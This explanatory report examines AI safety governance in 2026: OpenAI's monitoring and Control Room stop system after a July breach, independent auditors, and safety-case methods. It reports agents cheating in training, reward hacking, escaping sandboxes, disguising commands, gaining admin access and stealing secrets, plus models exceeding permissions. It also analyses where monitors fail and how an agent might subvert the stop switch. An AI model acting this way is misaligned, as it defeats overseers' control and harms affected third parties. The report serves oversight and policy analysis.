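| Problem in July | Proposal in September | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents had learned to cheat during training | Clean the training data and penalise attempts to hack the test environment | Graders may not detect the cheating |
| A service inside the sandbox had unknown flaws | Attack the sandbox and every connected service with models from frontier runs | These attacks are hazardous tests themselves |
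| Agents disguised some of their commands | Store transcripts where nobody can alter them | The original entry may already be false |
| Responders let a dangerous run continue | Pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time | Somebody may acknowledge the alert and still let the run continue |

The last row matters because people did respond to the alert of 27 June, so an automatic pause for unanswered alerts would not have stopped that evaluation. August's 30-minute rule might have. The two rules work best together, since the 30-minute rule covers staff who respond but hesitate, whereas the automatic pause only covers staff who do not respond.

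OpenAI also recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders penalised incriminating thoughts, the model could learn to leave them out without behaving better, and monitors would lose useful evidence. OpenAI further recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and blocking a run if this recognition exceeds set limits.

The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning, while the July breach happened during an evaluation. The guidelines are still relevant to the breach because agents had practised some of the same behaviour in training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, and that some of these attempts had earned rewards. However, a company that followed only the guidelines could run an evaluation like the one in July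 without a safety case.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Also on 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things that its instructions or permissions did not allow.

The decision rested on test results about how GPT-6.1 Astra tended to behave, not on the ability results that usually trigger safeguards. OpenAI had already released the first Astra model, with safeguards, after judging that it had reached the Critical level for cyber ability, so a dangerous ability was not enough to prevent a release.

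Reliability of this kind matters more as use grows. If a model exceeds its scope in one task out of 10,000, a company that runs 100,000 tasks a day would have about ten violations daily, and its monitors would have to catch the serious ones.

Shelving a finished model is costly, so OpenAI's decision to do so suggests more strongly than a written policy would that test results can change what the company does. But OpenAI has not published the model's failure rate or the rate it would have accepted. Without a limit set in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether the next model passes because it behaves better or because OpenAI has relaxed its standard.

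### October: how the monitoring works

On 29 October OpenAI described its monitoring system in more detail. As Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains, the system has four levels, and the later ones use more computing power:

- Probes search the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the price of many false alarms.
- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
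- An investigating agent reads the whole history and can run code in an isolated environment. There are separate investigators for security threats and for behaviour that researchers should study.
- On sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it alerts a person.

These levels are a filter and do not work like four independent safeguards. A case that one level discards usually goes no further, so each extra level reduces false alarms but can also lose real cases. If every level passes on 95% of the real ones, the share that reaches a person is

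$$0.95^4 \approx 81\%.$$

OpenAI partly compensates by sending the reviewer model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag, which serves as a continuous proof test of the probes. If the sample contains three real cases, the probes have probably missed about 60 in total. The sample is much less useful for rare events, because a single dangerous session that the probes miss has only a 5% chance of being included. A type of misbehaviour that the probes never detect would have to occur 59 separate times for a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one instance.

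The comparison with network logs is probably the most independent check because it does not rely on the agent's account. If an agent disguised a command, the logs might still show where its traffic went.

Coverage has improved since July, when the evaluations had no such monitoring. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, plus all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI monitors most workloads for other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This second group might include models like the one behind the July breach, a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's August rule already required monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluations at Sol's level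 or above, so there is some doubt about whether the company had fully put that rule into practice if it monitors only "most" of these workloads.

### What the replay cannot show

When OpenAI replayed the July activity, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

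The replay shows that the new monitors can detect this incident, which is a sensible minimum. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of the same types of behaviour. An attack by a different route could go unnoticed.

Even without that advantage, a single success would prove little, because one success in one trial is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 5%.

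The result also depends on the starting point. OpenAI's timeline shows the agents regaining internet access just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. An alert half an hour later would have come far more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI therefore seems to have measured from a later escape, probably on the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its virtual machine and then reached the internet. If so, agents had already been online for almost two days by then.

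A replay cannot show how people would have responded either. OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff time to interrupt the attack, and it probably would have, but staff also had time after the alert of 27 June. The replay leaves out the other alerts they would have had to handle at the same time, and it cannot measure how many false alarms the monitors raise in a normal week.

July's agents often wrote openly about cheating and breaking into systems. Astra's written reasoning reveals less, so the same monitors may do worse on newer models. Surprise tests run by outsiders, using new incidents and the current model, would be more informative.

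### November: four layers and a central stop switch

On 18 November OpenAI set out four layers of protection that apply from training to public release: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. The four levels of review described in October all belong to the monitoring layer. OpenAI holds one review before a model enters research, another before internal deployment and a third before external deployment.

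The review before internal deployment is particularly important because employees may then give the model access to the wider internet and the company's code, internal infrastructure and Slack messaging system. A model can therefore gain a lot of power to do harm without any public release. During research, by contrast, frontier models now train without live internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

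OpenAI has also built a central stop system called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how it works:

1. Every research task gets its own identifier, and any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification.
2. The software that runs the model asks Control Room for permission before it produces output.
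3. If staff or a monitor have stopped the task, Control Room refuses.

The model stops within 35 seconds of the decision. The delay exists because the software stores each permission for a short time instead of checking it again at every step. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

The 35 seconds covers only the last part of the response. If the monitors take 15 minutes to detect a problem and staff use the full 30 minutes to decide whether it is real, the agent can keep working for about 46 minutes. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. The new limits would cut this to about 31 minutes, so the shutdown would have come well before the agents read the stored secrets. However, an agent that worked about five times as fast could have read them within those 31 minutes. Further progress therefore depends on faster detection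 and decisions, and OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

Safeguards can fail silently, a common problem that Control Room handles well. If it breaks down, it blocks all requests until it recovers. OpenAI applied this rule to frontier research first and planned to extend it to other work. It also checks for models running outside the system.

A Control Room that keeps running but returns wrong answers is a harder case. An agent with administrator access might be able to make it approve everything, which would disable the stop command for every task at once. July's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, so the people who control the stop system need credentials and infrastructure that research agents cannot reach.

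### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

After its models' breaches, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said this decision was independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

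Before these pauses, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The pledge appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy but not in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The summer's pauses suggest that a company may pause without a binding rule, at least after a public embarrassment, but they do not show what it would do if pausing put it behind.

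Anthropic's Risk Reports have an advantage over OpenAI's approach because Anthropic has to justify the remaining risk in each one. OpenAI's monitoring figures describe individual safeguards but don't estimate the total risk.

Risk Reports every three to six months are too infrequent to keep safeguards matched to a model. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the agents' first message on 12 May and the alert of 19 July. That whole period could have fallen between two reports, so developers also need continuous measurements.

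Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework requires a safety case only after an assessment has placed a model at a critical level. This timing suits release decisions, but it means the requirement cannot protect the assessment itself, and July's breach happened while OpenAI was still measuring what the model could do. DeepMind may protect its tests in other ways, but the framework would be stronger if it also required a safety case for dangerous evaluations.

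OpenAI has added detailed operating rules to its thresholds, Anthropic has replaced fixed standards with a risk argument, and DeepMind relies most on thresholds. OpenAI's changes come closest to operational assurance, but partly because it had the most publicised failure and has disclosed the most about its repairs.

### A shared limit based on monitorability

InfoCom reported on 1 December that, under OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits, the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor how the models work. This would link a capability threshold directly to whether a safeguard still works, a link that is only loose in most existing frameworks.

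To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to each of the $N$ words (or parts of words) that actually come next, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute and without giving the model a dangerous task or any tools, which is a real advantage after July.

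Perplexity would be a poor measure to use alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. In July, longer reasoning and communication between agents made the same models more dangerous, and neither would have changed their perplexity. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

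## Who checks the developer

Most of the evidence that OpenAI's new monitoring works comes from OpenAI, and Anthropic writes its own Risk Reports. Both companies may be right about their models, but a company that loses money whenever it delays a release should not be the only judge of whether the release is safe.

### Four tests of independence

An assessor is independent if the people under assessment cannot shape the verdict. Four questions usually settle how far that is true:

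- Who pays? An assessor that lives on the developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy.
- Who chooses the questions? A developer can get an honest and favourable answer by asking only about the parts of its system that work.
- What access does the assessor get? Someone who reads only the written argument cannot tell whether a missing safeguard, like the human oversight that DeepMind's scheming case did not describe, is missing from the company too.
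- Who controls publication? A developer with a veto can publish the good reviews and bury the bad ones.

The choice of assessor matters as much as the choice of questions. Suppose that a competent auditor has a 30% chance of overlooking a certain serious problem. If the developer can ask three such auditors for a draft opinion and hire whichever is most favourable, its chance of a clean report is

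$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%,$$

provided that the auditors make their mistakes independently. None of the three has done anything dishonest.

Reviewers need skill as well as independence. Someone with no stake in the company and no knowledge of machine learning would pass the tests about money and influence but miss nearly every problem.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors check a company's own controls and report to its board, not to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive studies the company's risks and proposes a plan of what to examine over the coming months. Once the board approves the plan, the auditors gather evidence from documents, logs, incident records and interviews.

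Listed companies, banks and public bodies already have such a function. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance of AI developers extends to governance, organisational controls or compliance with safety frameworks. Most of this assurance concerns specific abilities of specific models.

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine the model's behaviour and the tests run on it, and give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities. They also cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest. System-level audits cover what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who may approve a release, who hears about a problem and who can overrule whom. Gomez and colleagues rate these as the cheapest and longest-lasting, because such arrangements seldom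 change. That may be too optimistic for a company like OpenAI, which changed its rules for alerts, reviews and shutdowns several times between August and November 2026.

Before July, an internal auditor at OpenAI could have asked who was able to stop an evaluation and how one team's findings reached the others. Asking this would have given the auditor a fair chance, which no test of the model offered, of finding the weaknesses behind the missed warnings of May and June.

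Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could be released between yearly audits. They suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies and checking some continuously. More frequent audits take more of the safety team's time.

Internal audit does well on access and badly on most of the other tests. The company pays the auditors, its board approves their questions, and outsiders would not normally see the report. Bringing in outside specialists under an internal chief would help with expertise and, to some extent, independence. It cannot help much if the board defers to a powerful founder, a problem Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper is a study of possible designs, so it offers no evidence on how well internal audit works at a frontier developer.

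### AI Assurance Levels

Two outside audits can both be honest and deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit, mainly of a particular system. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides.
- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. It also looks at risks across the whole company.
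- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's statements for granted.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification, strong enough to rule out any significant deception by the company.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally possible.

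AAL-1 and AAL-4 differ partly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. An auditor at AAL-1, the lowest level, can find an honest mistake, such as a test that does not measure what the company thinks it measures. But if the company gives the auditor altered logs, the audit may well confirm a false claim. METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, said its early review practice would not withstand a developer that tried to game it.

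Developers have a harder time gaming a test if they cannot see it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the prompts that an outside evaluator uses on its model, so it cannot train the model on them. The arrangement would be most useful for cybersecurity tests and for government evaluators, who may not want to reveal what they are looking for.

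Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire, as claims do in a well-maintained safety case. Each finding should list its assumptions and stop applying once an important one fails, which can happen within days or weeks.

They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between the industry and the firms that audit it. They would also create a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, all of which now assess AI companies and could gain from wider auditing. This is the sort of tie they want auditors to disclose, though it does not make their proposals wrong.

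### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews are the best record so far of what an outside assessor can add. The public version of Anthropic's report already contained much of the evidence that METR considered in its 2025 pilot, including ability tests, the behaviour of deployed models and information about safeguards.

The next published disagreement was sharper. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic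 had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A small sample is a problem here. If 15 people answer a survey and none says the model could do a certain job, as many as 18% of all staff might still say it could, at 95% confidence. Even a large survey would measure what employees believe, which is at best an indirect sign of what the model can do.

The argument also had a gap. Anthropic had looked for full automation of research, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of the work. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report to go on. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A safety case needs sound reasoning as well as a correct conclusion, because a developer could use the same unsound reasoning to approve its next model, for which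 the conclusion may be false.

The August report led to a disagreement about whether Anthropic's models had crossed its early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further after reading her colleagues' work. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her view that Anthropic appears to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An early warning is supposed to come while risk is still low, so the low risk doesn't show that the warning wasn't due.

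#### What readers could not see

METR published a larger study on the same day. It found that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic had let METR interview researchers and had given it test results for unreleased models.

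METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He still thought the trade-off was right, because publishing a recipe for faster research would worsen the danger METR had described.

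His argument is reasonable but also convenient, since the same secrets are worth a lot of money. METR could not tell which motive mattered more for a particular redaction. It could report that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, describe the important omissions, and state its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the evidence, but they at least know how much of it is missing.

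METR has worked under much weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched the gaps, but the researchers have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public.

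| Assessment in 2026 | What the assessors saw | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Public summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the assessors could not disclose the redactions by themselves |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
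| METR on the speed of research at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact; METR could report that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The last row of the table comes from a promise by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On 12 September 2026 he committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started.

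The team has six members. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company worries about leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but that it says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong reason. METR keeps the team separate, so colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work.

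Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the top tier. In the lowest tier, an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of the August Risk Report about chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also working with Anthropic at an early stage.

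Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The company still chooses the evaluator, however, and outside experts told Reuters that this was a concern. Reuters had also reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a lot of control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic apparently became more flexible as the talks went on.

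Anthropic compares METR's role at the company to bank regulation, in which a regulator places its own examiners inside a large bank. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that METR is there by invitation, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator or send the examiners home.

Anthropic has largely kept its pledge in the case of one evaluator. It is less clear how well the publication terms work. McCandlish says METR's November study began well before the pledge and was separate from it, so the study's heavy redactions are not evidence of how the new terms work. They still show how much the company may consider too sensitive to publish.

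### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. Zvi quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | Question | Access | Length and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | Four months, with a team of six |
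| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers this run only |
| Transluce | How good and how complete are the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 |
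| Goodfire | What does a model's internal activity reveal about problems in training? | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's assessment comes closest to checking a safety case. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that anyone reading their reasoning would notice it. The third claim is particularly hard to establish, because even if Apollo found no attempt in 3,000 randomly chosen internal sessions, there could still be about 1,000 attempts in every million sessions.

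Within its subject, METR can set its own priorities, choose what to search for and run its own experiments on the selected run. But OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

Transluce will check the tests instead of the models, which is valuable because a weak test can make every safety case that cites it misleading. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and Zvi thinks its agreement resembles ordinary contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to help than to an independent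 check.

#### Redactions and attestations

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company.

An unusual rule also bars Apollo from publishing what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can report this once it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI a say over publishing the kind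 of information that is least likely to be in a log.

### Is this the access that Altman promised?

Critics say the assessors do not have the "employee-like access" that Altman pledged. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that their access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

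Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar objections. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise, and that auditors need the access of an employee rather than a contractor's assignment. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more. Zvi writes that the dismissals were ostensibly about sharing information with an outside safety project. Whether or not they were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

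OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. The company presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding than what Altman asked for.

The critics are right that the agreements fall short of the pledge, if its words are given their ordinary meaning. Employees are not normally limited to speaking with approved colleagues about one training run for a few months. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also has exclusions but is much closer to the pledge. Still, OpenAI admitted the partners voluntarily, and even Zvi, who shares the critics' view, considers them credible and their questions worth asking. The most serious omission is probably that, as he points out, none of the four will check whether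 OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

### Duties in force, duties to come and promises

The law does not yet fill that gap. This is how the main instruments stood at the start of December 2026:

| Instrument | What it asks of a frontier developer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; report to the board on whether risk management is adequate | In force; signing the code is voluntary, obeying the Act is not |
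| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols and report serious incidents | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries | From 1 January 2028 |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

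The EU code comes closest of these to requiring internal audit. Under its eighth commitment, as Gomez and colleagues explain, a signatory must make someone responsible for assessing how it manages severe risks, and the results must go to the board or a similar body. The company decides whether to use its own auditors or hire others.

SB 53 relies more on disclosure. It requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to submit to an audit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, covers models deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight, so it is uncertain whether the framework would have applied to the research model in July's breach.

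Illinois is the first of these states to require an outside audit. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to MINT Research. AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, supported the bill. The audits are more than a year away, and they test only whether a company follows its own rules, so a company with undemanding rules could pass easily.

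Published frameworks suggest that this is a real danger. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Few frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capability level at which development would stop. The scores rate only the written frameworks, several of which have since changed, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. But an auditor who checks compliance has to start from the written framework.

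Two California bills introduced in 2025 were about the assessors themselves. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. An auditor's independence matters more under a scheme like SB 813's, because a company has an even stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier if the certificate protects it in court.

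Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the White House accord, which has no legal force. It has still had some effect, since OpenAI and Anthropic both cite it when they announce their evaluators. Such an accord works only as long as its signatories want to keep it. Amodei argues that one company backing away from its voluntary commitments could be enough to endanger the public.

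### Courts and attorneys general

The state can also challenge a developer after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI will be able to contest these allegations in court.

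A lawsuit is a surprisingly independent form of assessment by the four tests. The state pays its own lawyers and chooses the questions. It can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents, and much of what emerges may become public. But the process is slow and examines past conduct, and the lawyers want to win a case rather than find out whether next month's model is safe.

California and Delaware have another source of leverage over OpenAI. When their attorneys general allowed it to restructure as a for-profit public benefit corporation, they obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions. A board that took this requirement seriously would be much more receptive to an internal auditor's findings than one that also had to weigh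 the share price.

### Two proposals for shared rules

On 30 November both companies proposed stronger rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for American legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of development. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, and risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release. The law would also require developers to host embedded evaluators, which had been voluntary.

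InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, giving evaluators time to study it. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Authorities could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that followed the rules would remain liable for harm, whereas SB 813 would give them a defence. Remaining liable gives a developer a reason to fix problems that its auditors have missed.

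The proposal faces political resistance. President Trump has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress and let China catch up. Amodei responds that the US should tighten export controls at the same time, so that American companies can be careful without losing their lead.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Besides proof of adequate safeguards at each shared capability threshold, OpenAI wants industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. These limits could change as safety techniques improve. The company argues for common standards partly because of competition. It says it had to decide on its pause in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable rules, and People Matters reports its view that shared standards would stop careful developers from losing ground.

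This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. But InfoCom notes that OpenAI does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. The rule would mean little if each developer could decide for itself whether its proof was good enough.

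## Do methods from other industries carry over to frontier AI?

Safety cases, proof tests and operating limits come from industries that run physical equipment. A frontier model differs from a reactor or an aircraft in several ways, some of which could make a borrowed method useless or leave a developer overconfident.

### The argument by analogy

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, reduce the usual reasoning to three steps:

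1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries offer techniques that people can translate to frontier AI.
3. Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.

The argument depends on developers bringing over at least some of the relevant techniques. If they borrow only the name, the second step becomes irrelevant, the conclusion loses its support, and they have no reason to expect the benefits.

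Two of the papers that started the field argue from the use of safety cases in other industries. Buhl and colleagues point to nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, cite six British industries.

The condition, read literally, is easy to meet because one borrowed technique is enough, and Carlucci and colleagues alone used three. It is harder to say whether developers have adopted the most important techniques, and whether those still work on a model. The first step is only that industries have used safety cases, not that safety cases made them safer.

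### Approval after the fact

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases justify releasing a finished model, whereas in other industries the safety case begins with the design. Aerospace engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but the main reason to trust the aircraft is the long series of design decisions that came before the test. An AI safety case tends to argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong with it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues say they "specifically focus on deployment decisions".

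By that stage the developer has already made some of its most important choices, such as whether to filter dangerous biology out of the training data or reject an architecture that hides the model's reasoning. Astra may have such an architecture, since its reported design can do more of its work without producing text. In a safety case written for Astra's release, the developer could report that the model is harder to monitor and add safeguards to compensate. If the developer had begun the case earlier, it would have had to explain why the design's benefits justified making the model harder to monitor.

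Feakins and colleagues also object to a 2025 paper by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues, which they read as suggesting that arguments about organisational and training culture matter only for low-capability systems. They think a more capable model needs a safer organisation around it. Events at OpenAI support this view, since responders there traced the June alert to the right evaluation and still let the evaluation run.

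Other complaints are about how well safety cases are written. One published template includes the claim that a system poses "no risk" of novel cyberattacks, which no amount of evidence could establish. It also attaches evidence directly to the claim, without the argument that should connect the two.

The criticised authors have some good replies. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues note that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. It also asks developers to look for harm from interactions between subsystems, as well as from each subsystem alone. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, go further and rest their case on four claims:

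- The model has become good at a debating game used in training.
- Being good at the game implies being mostly honest.
- Continued training keeps the model from becoming much less honest during use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Most of this is about how the developer trains the model, so it answers the charge directly. By its own account, it also depends on unsolved research problems. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains that AISI's alignment team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel. Researchers can write this kind of safety case before the system exists and use it to see what is missing.

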